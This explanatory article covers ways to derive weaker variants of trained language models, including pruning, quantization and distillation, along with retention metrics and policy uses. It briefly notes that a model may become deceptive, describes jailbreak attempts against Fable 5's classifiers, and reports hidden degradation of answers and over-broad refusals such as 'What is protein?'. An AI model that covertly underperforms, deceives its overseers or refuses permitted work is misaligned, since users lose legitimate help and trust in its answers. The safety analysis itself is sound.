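# Producing weaker versions of a trained AI model without retraining it

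## What it means to make a trained model weaker

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Training one means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, using an enormous body of text, and only a few institutions can afford to do this at the largest scale. A developer who has trained a model may still want a second version that is smaller, cheaper to run or less capable, for example to run on a phone or to keep a hazardous skill away from the public. Training that version from scratch would mean paying again, so researchers have developed ways to derive it from the finished model. They delete parts of the network, stop its computation partway, extract a smaller network contained in the large one, or train a small model to imitate the large one.

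The *full model* is the model the developer starts from, and a *reduced-capability variant* is a version derived from it that performs worse, either in general or in one chosen domain. Most of the relevant experiments come from engineers who wanted to make models smaller while keeping their ability, so they count a drop in score as damage. A developer who wants a weaker model may want that drop, so a method the engineers reject as too destructive can be worth considering.

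### The parts that can be cut

Almost all current language models are transformers. The easiest way to see what one could cut from a transformer is to follow a single token through it. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed list. The list for Qwen3-8B, an openly published model with about eight billion weights, has 151,936 entries. The model first replaces the token with its embedding, a vector of several thousand numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3-8B, Meta's model of similar size). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this running vector, the *residual stream*, as a shared channel. The embedding goes in first, and every later component takes the current vector as input and adds its output back.

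Each layer makes two additions. With $h_i$ for the running vector of the token at position $i$, they are

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \mathrm{Attention}(h_1, \dots, h_i), \qquad h_i \leftarrow h_i + \mathrm{FeedForward}(h_i).$$

The attention part consists of a few dozen attention heads that work in parallel. Each head scores how relevant every token so far is to the current one and brings over a mixture of information from the tokens that score high, so "bank" can get a different vector after "river" than after "savings". The feed-forward part works on the current token alone (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). Each of its thousands of neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, applies a simple nonlinear function, and adds its own fixed direction, scaled by the result, back to the vector. After the last layer, the model multiplies the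 vector by an output matrix to get one score for every token in the list, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Parts of the model can be removed because each layer adds its output to a shared vector. If one removes layer 20, layer 21 receives the vector as layer 19 left it, with the same shape but without layer 20's contribution. The model still runs, as it does if one deletes a head or a neuron or sets a single weight to zero. Because every layer passes on a vector of the same shape, one can also apply the output matrix halfway through the layers to get an early guess at the answer, which is the idea behind early exit.

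This picture is slightly simplified. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that real layers also contain normalization steps and sometimes gated feed-forward units. The later layers were also trained with the missing contribution in place. A model will almost certainly still run after a cut, but one has to measure how well it performs.

Many recent models have one more part. A mixture-of-experts model splits the feed-forward part of a layer into many small networks, the experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, give the standard form. The router computes a probability $p_i(x)$ for each expert $E_i$ from the running vector $x$, keeps the $k$ most probable experts, and the layer outputs

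$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_i(x)\, E_i(x),$$

plus the output of any shared experts, which run for every token. Their own model has 128 experts and uses 8 per token, so only about 1 billion of its 14 billion weights do any work on a given token.

The experts in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model tend to specialize in low-level patterns such as prepositions and punctuation, so there is usually no chemistry expert to delete. When Wang and colleagues kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, an ordinary model lost about 10 percentage points on that subject's questions, while a model they had trained from the start to group its experts by topic lost about 1 point.

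### Weaker, missing a domain, or refusing

People call a model "weakened" when it is worse at everything, when it has lost its ability in one domain, such as virology, but is otherwise intact, or when it has a capability but refuses to use it. Only the first two are reduced-capability variants, because a model that refuses still has the capability.

Removing part of a trained model can weaken some of its abilities much more than others. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed one layer at a time from several models and retested them. Losing certain single layers caused sharp drops in school mathematics and code writing but barely affected summarization, and the sensitive layers were in different places in different model families. So a developer can't simply set a model to be 20% weaker, and has to test whether a cut has reduced the intended abilities.

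On a test, a model that refuses requests in a domain can look the same as one that lacks ability in it. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. With Fable 5, separate AI systems (classifiers) check for requests that are about cybersecurity, about biology and chemistry, or aimed at copying the model's abilities, and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests as a fallback. Mythos 5, which only a small group of approved organizations can use, has some of these safeguards lifted. Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on tests of hacking skill, which Anthropic attributes to the fallback in its system card for the two models. The underlying model still has the skill, since Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, scores far ahead of Opus 4.8 on the same kind of test.

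How well such a barrier works depends on who is trying to get past it. A public bug bounty of over 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak (a general-purpose method of defeating the safeguards), but Anthropic also disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. According to Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power*, the same release, Fable 5, also launched with interventions that made it less effective on requests about developing frontier language models, without telling the user. Users therefore couldn't distinguish these hidden limits from a real lack of ability. After AI researchers complained, the company said it would make the interventions visible.

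### How much training "without retraining" involves

Strictly speaking, almost all of the methods involve some training. When developers advertise a smaller model "without retraining", they usually mean that the training is short or happened earlier. It helps to sort the methods by what they need.

Some methods, such as deleting the smallest weights or reading an answer from a middle layer, need no data or further training. Others need *calibration data*, a small sample of text run through the model to decide what to remove. Wanda, a popular pruning method, uses this sample to find the weights that matter least given the signals that pass through them. SparseGPT does something similar and also adjusts the remaining weights by solving a least-squares problem. Some methods use *repair training*, a short round of training after the cut to recover some of the lost performance. Others need *preparatory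 training*, which the developer does once, before producing any variants, so that each variant then takes little compute to produce. Training a new, smaller student model on the full model's outputs takes the most compute.

*UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) and *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (Wagner, Roux and colleagues, 2025) report how long most of this takes for Meta's 8-billion-weight models.

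| What the method needs | Example | Time to produce the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration data | Wanda | 41 seconds (von Rad and colleagues) to 3 minutes (Wagner and colleagues) |
| Calibration data | SparseGPT | about 4 minutes (von Rad and colleagues) |
| Repair training, one layer at a time | Wanda, then local repair | 1.4 hours (Wagner and colleagues) |
| Repair training, whole model | Wanda, then fine-tuning | 19 hours (Wagner and colleagues) |
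| A new student | Minitron | 120 to 140 hours, estimated (von Rad and colleagues) |

The last row understates the gap. The repair runs used one graphics card. The estimate for Minitron, a pair of half-size student models that Nvidia derived from the full model, assumes 20,480 GB of graphics memory, which would take 256 cards with 80 GB each.

The benefit of spending extra hours on repair varies a lot. Wagner and colleagues deleted half the weights of Llama-3-8B, and without repair the model averaged 56.6% on seven standard tests. Local repair, which adjusts one layer at a time until its output matches that of the full model, raised this to 58.2%. Fine-tuning the whole model took over thirteen times as long and reached 58.1%. A developer who wants a weaker model might forgo the 1.6-point gain and stop after three minutes, since repair is meant to undo the weakening. But repair is also the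 obvious way to restore abilities that the developer didn't intend to weaken.

The table leaves out the work of preparing a model, because the amount per variant depends on how many variants the developer makes. *FlexRank* (Zaccone, Laskaridis and colleagues, 2026) starts from a finished model, splits each weight matrix into components ordered by importance, and trains a series of nested sizes to match the full model's outputs. The developer can then choose a size by dropping components. EMO's preparation is the original training run, on a trillion tokens, so a developer can't apply it to a model already trained the ordinary way.

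Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, also shrinks a model, but the aim is usually to lose no capability. Von Rad and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B at 4 bits per weight took up 5.4 GB instead of 15 GB and kept over 99% of its knowledge score, though one of the two 4-bit versions kept only 81% of its reasoning score.

### Measuring what is left

Percentages like these are *retention* figures, meaning the variant's score divided by the full model's score on the same test. Three tests are common. MMLU measures general knowledge with four-option questions on school and university subjects. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and the model has to write out its answers. WMDP asks multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber hazards. Researchers use it to check whether a removal worked, so a low score is the goal.

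Multiple choice creates a problem for retention, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. Suppose that the full model scores 80% and the variant 60%. Raw retention is 60/80, or 75%. But the full model was only 55 points above guessing and the variant is 35 points above it, so the variant has kept 35/55, or 64%, of what there was to lose. In general, with $f$ for the full model's score, $v$ for the variant's and $c$ for chance,

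$$\text{retention above chance} = \frac{v - c}{f - c}.$$

Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization*, the documentation for a public leaderboard of open models, makes the same subtraction. It sets $c$ to one divided by the number of options and counts any score below that as zero. For written answers it sets $c$ to zero, since random text is very unlikely to be correct. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses a stricter floor, the score of the best constant answer, so that a broken model gets no credit for always picking the most common option.

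Correcting for chance can change the conclusion. Von Rad and colleagues report raw ratios, and their main finding is that compressed models keep factual knowledge far better than reasoning. In one of their tests, Wanda deleted two of every four neighbouring weights in Llama-3.1-8B, and MMLU fell from 61.4% to 27.6%. The model kept 45% of its raw score but only 7% of its score above chance. It kept 6% on GSM8K, so in this case the advantage of knowledge over reasoning almost disappears after the correction. With a looser pattern that still deletes half the weights, the correction lowers MMLU retention from 66% to 43%, compared with 25% on GSM8K. For one of the Minitron students, the correction leaves the gap unchanged, at 99% on MMLU and 39% on GSM8K. The bias towards knowledge therefore looks real, but raw ratios exaggerate it.

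Retention percentages can also overstate how much reasoning ability remains. The looser Wanda variant has a reported reasoning retention of 40%, averaged over three tests, but it kept only about 25% on the two with written answers. The average is higher because of GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions, where the variant scored 23.3% against the full model's 33.3%. That counts as 70% retention, even though guessing would score 25%, slightly more than the variant did and not far below the full model.

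Even after subtracting chance, a multiple-choice score can overstate how well a weakened model answers in its own words, because recognizing an answer is easier than producing one. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) took questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly both in its own words and from a list of options, then pruned half its weights with Wanda and repeated the questions. On 39% of the Swahili questions and 12% of the English ones, the pruned model still picked the right option but no longer wrote the right answer. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the full model wrote "Around 1427", while the pruned one wrote "the 15th century". The first token of the correct answer had fallen to third among the pruned model's candidates.

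In the 8-billion-weight model, much of the ability that pruning seemed to remove could be recovered with a few more attempts, which matters to anyone who wants a capability gone. Across all the languages tested, pruning lowered the share of questions that the model got right on its single most likely answer from 46.9% to 37.8%. The share that it got right at least once in ten random attempts fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. One worked example in the prompt cut the Swahili loss from 23.5 points to 5.5. However, Wen and colleagues found that smaller Qwen models more often lose the ability to recognize the answer as well.

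## Why a developer might want a weaker version

Most people who shrink a model want to save money, but there are also safety reasons for weakening one, and these predate today's language models. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "stunting" to mean limiting an AI system's intellectual faculties or its access to information, for example by running it on slow hardware. He noted that a system stunted enough to be safe may be too stunted to be useful. In 2015 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed avoiding this problem by distilling a powerful system into compact ones that could still learn and solve problems but contained very little knowledge. Developers would then give each one only the knowledge its task required.

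Bostrom and Drexler worried mainly about what an AI system might do on its own, while current proposals focus at least as much on how people might misuse one. Developers also use weaker models to monitor stronger ones, reasoning that a model too weak to deceive its developers is easier to trust.

### Responding to an incident

A company may find out after release that its model is dangerous, perhaps because testing missed something or users found a way to get more capability out of it than anyone expected. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the possible responses into five classes.

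| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block people with a record of misuse, or serve only an approved list |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour |
| Restrict capabilities or features | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can take in, remove a dangerous capability |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, replace the model with a narrower one |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut the power, delete it |

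Reduced-capability variants appear twice in this list, once as a model with a dangerous capability removed and once as a narrower replacement model. In practice, they are the most drastic option short of shutdown. A rate cap or a filter leaves the full model running, so it helps only if the company knows which users or requests to stop. A variant replaces the full model for everyone, but customers still have a working model.

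Companies have reason to hesitate before withdrawing a model that customers depend on. Shutting it down can break customers' applications and send them to a competitor, and in some industries it could lead to deaths. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had built anything on either. O'Brien and colleagues expect withdrawal to get harder as more people adopt these models and use them for more sensitive work. A milder correction, such as weakening the model, does less harm if the alarm turns out to be false, so the company can act earlier and on less evidence.

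The argument assumes that the company can tell what to remove. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a scenario in which attackers use another company's leaked model to write prompts that defeat a developer's filters. The attackers extract many kinds of dangerous information, the worst being a process for making rabies airborne. A variant without virology knowledge would address the rabies risk but not the others. A variant that is worse at everything would reduce more of the risks, but customers would also lose more of what they rely on. If the problem is that the model itself has become deceptive, a weaker version made from the same weights may well be deceptive too.

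### A fallback prepared in advance

O'Brien and colleagues want developers to define fallbacks before an emergency, especially for customers whose work is safety-critical, so that they don't have to start building a replacement during one. In the rabies scenario, the developer withdraws the model completely, and these customers switch to less capable systems or to human operators.

A good fallback must lack whatever caused the emergency but still be capable enough for the customers' work. These requirements are in tension, and nobody knows in advance what the emergency will be, so a developer might want several fallbacks of different strengths. This is one of the better arguments for methods that produce many variants from a single preparation.

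In June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the only way to comply was to disable both models for every customer. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, kept running. Customers therefore had a fallback, but it was an older model rather than a weaker version of Fable 5. Anthropic later restored Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

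A weaker variant might have kept more of the service going. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak that unlocked Fable 5's hacking skills. Removing those skills from the weights would in principle address that worry, because a jailbreak can't bring out a skill the model doesn't have. But Anthropic also said that the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. If that is right, a variant would have had to be worse at hacking than those models to satisfy the same objection. Anthropic would also have had to persuade the government that the variant fell outside the order.

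### Different capability for different users

A student learning how chatbots work doesn't need a model that can find security holes in an operating system. Toh and Jain (2026) therefore propose three tiers of access in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. The lowest tier, for learning, consists of deliberately limited models that anyone can use anonymously. The middle tier gives researchers and businesses more capability if they register and accept some monitoring. The top tier is for vetted organizations, whose use the operator records and can cut off. Toh and Jain suggest small or distilled models for the lowest tier, arguing that these provide most of the educational value with much less potential for misuse.

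The scheme needs a way to decide which tier a derived model belongs in. Existing rules often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU's AI Act, as Toh and Jain note, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk. Pruning can remove much of a model's capability, but the compute already used to train it stays the same, so training compute alone can't distinguish a badly weakened variant from the full model. Toh and Jain would prefer to use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide most cases at the border of the top tier. They would still keep training compute as a minimum, which could hold a variant in a higher tier than its abilities justify if it inherits the full model's count.

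Anthropic instead creates tiers by keeping one set of weights and changing the safeguards around it, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It also planned a third tier for selected biologists, which would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. In September 2026, Anthropic again released one model in two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

Safeguards outside a model's weights are easy to adjust. When Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026, Anthropic gave it the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that every user could ask it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The safeguards still blocked it from searching compiled programs, which attackers more often want it to do. If these permissions had been built into the weights, Anthropic would have had to make and test another variant to change them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, raises a similar objection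 to distilling a model into specialized versions, because a developer would need several to cover different uses and would have to maintain them all. It reports that developers currently rely more on safeguards added after training, which they can implement and assess more reliably.

The drawback of a barrier is that the full capability remains behind it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 concedes that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. The classifiers would be no help then. Someone who stole a variant without those abilities would get only the variant. That is a real advantage, but a limited one if the company keeps the full model on servers that are just as easy to break into. (A later section describes models whose tiers are built into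 the weights.)

Neither method avoids the problem that the same skill can be useful or dangerous depending on who uses it. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapy uses such viruses to deliver treatment, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. The model did better than specialized protein models without being explicitly trained for the task. A public version without this skill would be less useful to medical researchers, so someone still has to decide who gets the full model.

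### Holding back one skill during training

A developer could also try to keep a model from becoming good at hacking during training. Although this doesn't weaken a finished model, it gives some idea of how separable hacking skill is from other abilities. Anthropic reported that while training Claude Opus 4.7 it tried to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them relative to its other abilities. Opus 4.7 was less capable at cyber tasks than Claude Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable in general, so the comparison can't show how well the efforts worked.

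In a later account, quoted by the software developer Willison, Anthropic says it intentionally avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Opus 5 still improved substantially at them because it had become more capable overall. It comes close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but remains well behind at exploiting them. So the ability to find flaws seems to come largely from being good at software, while the ability to exploit them may depend more on specific practice. Other differences between the two models could account for part of the gap. Still, the comparison suggests that some parts of hacking ability are much harder than others to remove without also weakening ordinary programming.

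### The dispute over hidden weakening

When Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, it had hidden limits on its help with developing frontier language models. Unlike with its other safeguards, Fable 5 answered these requests itself, but less well, instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. Willison (2026) quotes the original description, which lists three possible methods: modifying the prompt, using a steering vector (a fixed direction added to the running vector inside the model to push its behaviour one way), or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning (which trains a small set of weights and leaves the rest unchanged). The last two alter the model's own computation, so this safeguard was closer to a reduced-capability variant than anything else Anthropic announced for Fable 5.

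Anthropic had separate reasons for the restriction and for hiding it. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a ban does little to stop the people most willing to break it. In a statement that Willison reproduces, the company said it hid the safeguard because users can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can target a narrower set of requests, which would let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives. The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

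In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) collected furious reactions from researchers. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy anti-science and therefore anti-safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared the policy would harm medical research that involves building AI. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* also raises the concern that academics could no longer benchmark the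 model properly.

The day after the launch, Anthropic backed down and said it would visibly send flagged requests of this kind to Opus 4.8. A spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the restriction entirely.

I think the 0.03% figure doesn't measure the main harm of the secrecy. Hidden weakening might affect very few requests, but no user can rule out being affected, so everyone has some reason to distrust a poor answer. Anthropic's technical argument was sound but limited, and the company's warning about false positives supports it. The reversal didn't address Howard's objection, because outsiders still got a weaker model for this work than Anthropic's staff could use.

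False positives were already a nuisance. The day after launch, a journalist at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus 4.8, though the question later received a normal answer. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of affected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the company was deliberately conservative at launch and knew that legitimate scientific and security work would get caught, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic said fewer than 5% of sessions had any fallback. That figure includes correct detections as well as mistakes, so it doesn't measure how often the classifiers were wrong.

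A variant without the hazardous skill would not need a classifier to infer a user's purpose. If removing the skill left ordinary biology intact, the variant would answer "What is protein?" like any other question. However, every user would lose the skill, including those a classifier would correctly have let through.

### Publishing the weights

All of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly published models from their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. Toh and Jain point out that once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can't monitor that copy, limit its use, update its safeguards or withdraw it. That person can fine-tune the model, merge it with others, connect it to tools and pass the result on. The developer tested only the original, so its safety results are weak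 evidence about these modified versions. Toh and Jain cite work in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing.

If refusals are that easy to remove, limiting what the model can do is more promising. A developer could keep the full model private and publish a variant without the hazardous capability. People would still get most of the benefits of open weights, such as running a model privately, adapting it to neglected languages, auditing it independently and relying less on a few large companies.

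Releasing a weaker version's weights openly demands more from the method than any other use, because the removal has to survive anything that anyone does to the weights afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum warns that fine-tuning on a small dataset may restore capabilities that a developer has removed, and that a model may infer missing knowledge from related things it still knows. A user can also paste the missing information into the prompt. If people find a way to restore what was removed, the company can replace a hosted model but can't recall a published one. Toh and Jain therefore treat resistance to hostile fine-tuning as the test that matters for open release. A generally weak model is probably harder to restore than one with a single skill removed, since someone would have to rebuild its general ability, but it is also less worth publishing.

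### The older model as a rival

For any hosted service, the obvious alternative to weakening a model is to use the company's previous one. Anthropic, for example, diverts high-risk requests to Opus 4.8, which was already in service and familiar to customers. According to Axios, Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete those requests. A new method of weakening models has to offer something that an older model doesn't.

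A weaker variant of the current model has little advantage over an older model as an emergency replacement. Pruning can produce a variant of a small model in a few minutes, but testing it takes far longer. Anthropic said in its statement on the shutdown that it and outside groups had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch. A variant would have to be tested before the emergency, while an older model already has been. The variant has the advantage only when no suitable older model exists, perhaps because the developer is new or has retired its earlier models.

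A developer who needs one fallback will usually save money by keeping an older model instead of weakening the current one. The developer has already paid to train the older model, so keeping it costs only the servers and the maintenance. Pruning the current model is also cheap, and the pruned version may be cheaper to run if it is smaller. Distilling a student or preparing a family of nested models costs more, though the developer can spread the expense over many variants. A developer who needs ten fallbacks of different strengths may not have enough older models.

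The older model's best advantage is that months of public use have shown how it behaves, including under attack. Toh and Jain point out that tests of a published model don't carry over to its descendants. This applies just as much to a descendant that the developer makes itself, and cutting a model may damage its safety training (a later section examines this). The older model also had a separate training run, so it is less likely to share a flaw that arose while the newer one was being trained. It could still share one, because companies tend to reuse their data and methods. Anthropic found similar, low rates of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8.

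A weaker version derived from the full model might fit existing products better than a different model would. It would normally use the same tokens and prompt format as the full model and have learned much of the same style, so instructions that a customer wrote for the full model have a decent chance of working. Switching to another model can need more care. Anthropic switches automatically in its own apps, but in its main programming interface, which other companies' software uses to access the model, a flagged request fails by default and returns a reason. Developers have to write their own fallback or opt in to Anthropic's. However, the derived version's advantage depends on the cut preserving the abilities that a customer's instructions rely on. Cuts often damage some abilities far more than others, so those instructions could also fail in new ways.

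The strongest reason to derive a weaker model, rather than fall back on an older one, is that derivation could target a single hazardous domain. An older model is weaker at nearly everything, so a biologist whose harmless question triggers a classifier loses the full model's reasoning as well as its knowledge of virology. A variant with only virology removed would keep the reasoning. The older models available as fallbacks also become more capable with each generation. The system card for Fable 5 names the most recent Opus model as the fallback. By July that was Opus 5, which came close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities and needed nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5. A developer in that position has to use an even older model as a safe fallback and give up more general ability each time. A derived variant can do better only if the developer can remove a hazardous skill and leave the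 rest of the model intact.

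## Removing weights, neurons and experts

The most direct way to make a weaker version of a trained model is pruning, which means deleting part of the network. The deleted parts can be as small as single weights or as large as whole experts. (The next section covers whole layers.) The developer ranks the parts by an importance score, and computing most scores requires calibration text. The choice of text matters at least as much as the choice of score, because it largely determines which abilities the model keeps.

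### Single weights

The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero. It needs no data, but it works poorly on large language models. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) tested it on OPT-175B, an open model from Meta with 175 billion weights. Deleting up to about 10% of the weights didn't reduce accuracy much, but accuracy collapsed when more than 30% were deleted. Deleting half the weights lowered the model's average score on five standard tests from 70.3% to 31.1%, close to random guessing.

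A weight's effect depends on its input as well as its size. Each weight multiplies one number in the incoming vector, so a small weight on a large input can contribute more than a large weight on a small input. Better methods therefore estimate how much a layer's output would change if a weight were removed.

To do this for one neuron, write its incoming weights as a row $w$ and its inputs on the calibration data as a matrix $X$, with one row per input and one column per token. The neuron's weighted sums are then $wX$, and the damage from pruning is the squared difference between the old sums and the new ones. This damage depends on the inputs only through the matrix $H = XX^\top$. Its diagonal entries give the strength of each input, and its other entries show how far two inputs rise and fall together. Optimal Brain Surgeon, which Hassibi, Stork and Wolff published in 1993, gives the best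 way to delete the weight $w_m$:

$$\delta = -\frac{w_m}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}\, H^{-1}_{:,m}, \qquad \varepsilon_m = \frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}.$$

Adding the vector $\delta$ to the weights sets $w_m$ to zero and adjusts the others to compensate as well as possible. The error $\varepsilon_m$ remains after this adjustment, so the best weight to delete is the one with the smallest $\varepsilon_m$. The method is called second-order because it approximates the network's loss near the trained weights by a quadratic function. For a single layer, the error is already quadratic, so the formula is exact.

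Suppose a neuron has two similar inputs, each with norm 1, and their inner product is 0.9. Deleting a weight of 0.5 on the first input causes an error of 0.25 if nothing else changes. The formula also adds 0.45 to the weight on the second input, which reduces the error to 0.0475.

Applying this exactly to a large model would take far too long. Each row of a weight matrix has its own pattern of deletions and so needs its own matrix inverse, which makes the total computation grow with the fourth power of the model's width. SparseGPT goes through the columns in a fixed order and compensates for each deletion only with weights in later columns. All rows can then share one sequence of inverses, so the computation grows with only the third power of the width. The method prunes one layer at a time, and its only objective is to reproduce that layer's original outputs on 128 passages of web text.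 Pruning OPT-175B took about four hours on a single graphics card. With half its weights removed, the model averaged 70.5%, as good as the full model.

Wanda, which Sun, Liu and colleagues published in 2023, leaves out the compensation. It scores each weight by its size times the norm of its input,

$$|w_j| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2,$$

and deletes the weights with the lowest scores. The square of this score is the error that deleting the weight would cause if the other weights stayed as they were (0.25 in the example above). A weight of 0.1 whose input has norm 10 scores 1.0, while a weight of 0.5 whose input has norm 1 scores 0.5. Magnitude pruning would delete the first of these and Wanda would delete the second.

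The fraction of weights removed is therefore a poor guide to how much weaker a model has become. With half its weights gone, OPT-175B was either intact or useless, depending on the score used to choose which weights to remove. The damage also depends on the model's size. Frantar and Alistarh used SparseGPT to remove half the weights from OPT models and measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. The smallest model's perplexity rose from 27.7 to 36.9, while the largest model's didn't rise at all. They suspect that larger models have more spare capacity. OPT dates from 2022, and newer models may have less to spare. Removing half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with Wanda badly damaged it, as described earlier, though that model is also much smaller than OPT-175B.

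A single run of SparseGPT can produce several fallbacks of different strengths, because it prunes the layers in order. The developer can take the first ten layers from the pruned model and the rest from the original, or the first twenty, and so on. Frantar and Alistarh found that later layers were more sensitive to pruning, so pruning the earlier layers first does the least damage for a given number of pruned layers. Producing the additional variants takes almost no extra work, but each one needs its own tests.

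Pruning single weights usually doesn't make a model much faster. A matrix with half its entries set to zero keeps its shape, and a graphics card still multiplies by the zeros. To skip them, it would have to store and look up their positions, which can take longer than the multiplications. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Mosaic Pruning* that the irregular patterns left by SparseGPT and Wanda often need special hardware or software before they save any time. Recent Nvidia cards support one regular pattern, with two zeros in every group of four weights. This restriction means removing some weights that would be better kept, which harms small models more. The pattern raised the perplexity of a 2.7-billion-weight OPT model from 12.5 to 17.2, compared with 13.5 when SparseGPT could put the zeros anywhere.

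Scattered zeros can save memory even if they don't make the model faster. If half the weights are zero and the rest take 4 bits each, a map of the zeros adds 1 bit per weight, for an average of 3 bits. A developer who only wants a less capable model may not mind the lack of speedup, but would still pay nearly as much to run it as to run the original.

### Neurons and attention heads

Structured pruning deletes whole units, so the matrices shrink. A neuron in a feed-forward layer has a row of incoming weights (two rows in gated layers) and a column of outgoing ones, and deleting the neuron deletes them all. Deleting half the neurons in a layer halves the size of its matrices and leaves an ordinary dense network that runs faster on any hardware. Deleting an attention head similarly deletes its slice of each matrix in the attention part. In many recent models, though, several heads share some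 of these slices, so a developer has to remove the whole group to get the full saving. A developer can also narrow the running vector, but then every matrix that reads from it or writes to it has to shrink too.

Removing weights in groups, such as whole neurons, usually does more damage than removing the same number individually, because the important weights in a group are removed along with the unimportant ones. Frantar and Alistarh give the example of an image-recognition network that can easily lose 90% of its individual weights, but is hard to cut by more than half in whole columns without losing accuracy, even with extensive retraining.

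Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, pruned neurons in six mixture-of-experts models without any retraining. Their score extends the idea behind Wanda. For neuron $i$ in a given expert it is

$$I_i = \Big(\sum_t \big[p(t)\, a_i(t)\big]^2\Big)^{1/2} \lVert w_i \rVert_2,$$

where $p(t)$ is the weight that the router gives the expert on token $t$, $a_i(t)$ is how strongly the neuron responds, and $w_i$ is the direction that the neuron adds to the running vector. They computed this score on eleven kinds of text and combined the results in two ways. The summed version adds up a neuron's scores, so kinds of text that produce large scores count for more. The balanced version first rescales each kind of text to the same total and then takes the neuron's highest score, so a neuron can survive by mattering to just one of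 them. The table gives average retention over 13 tests.

| Model | 75% of neurons kept (summed) | 50% kept (summed) | 50% kept (balanced) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 92.6% | 61.0% | 44.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 91.1% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| OLMoE | 95.3% | 83.4% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 96.8% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 97.6% | 83.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 93.9% | 88.5% | 85.7% |

Removing a quarter of these neurons lowers every model's performance by less than a tenth. Removing half lowers it by 12% to 56%, depending on the model, so a developer can't predict a variant's strength from its size or from another model's results. These figures are raw ratios that aren't corrected for guessing, so they probably overstate how much performance Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE kept. Both started from averages of only about 46%, so guessing may account for more of their remaining scores.

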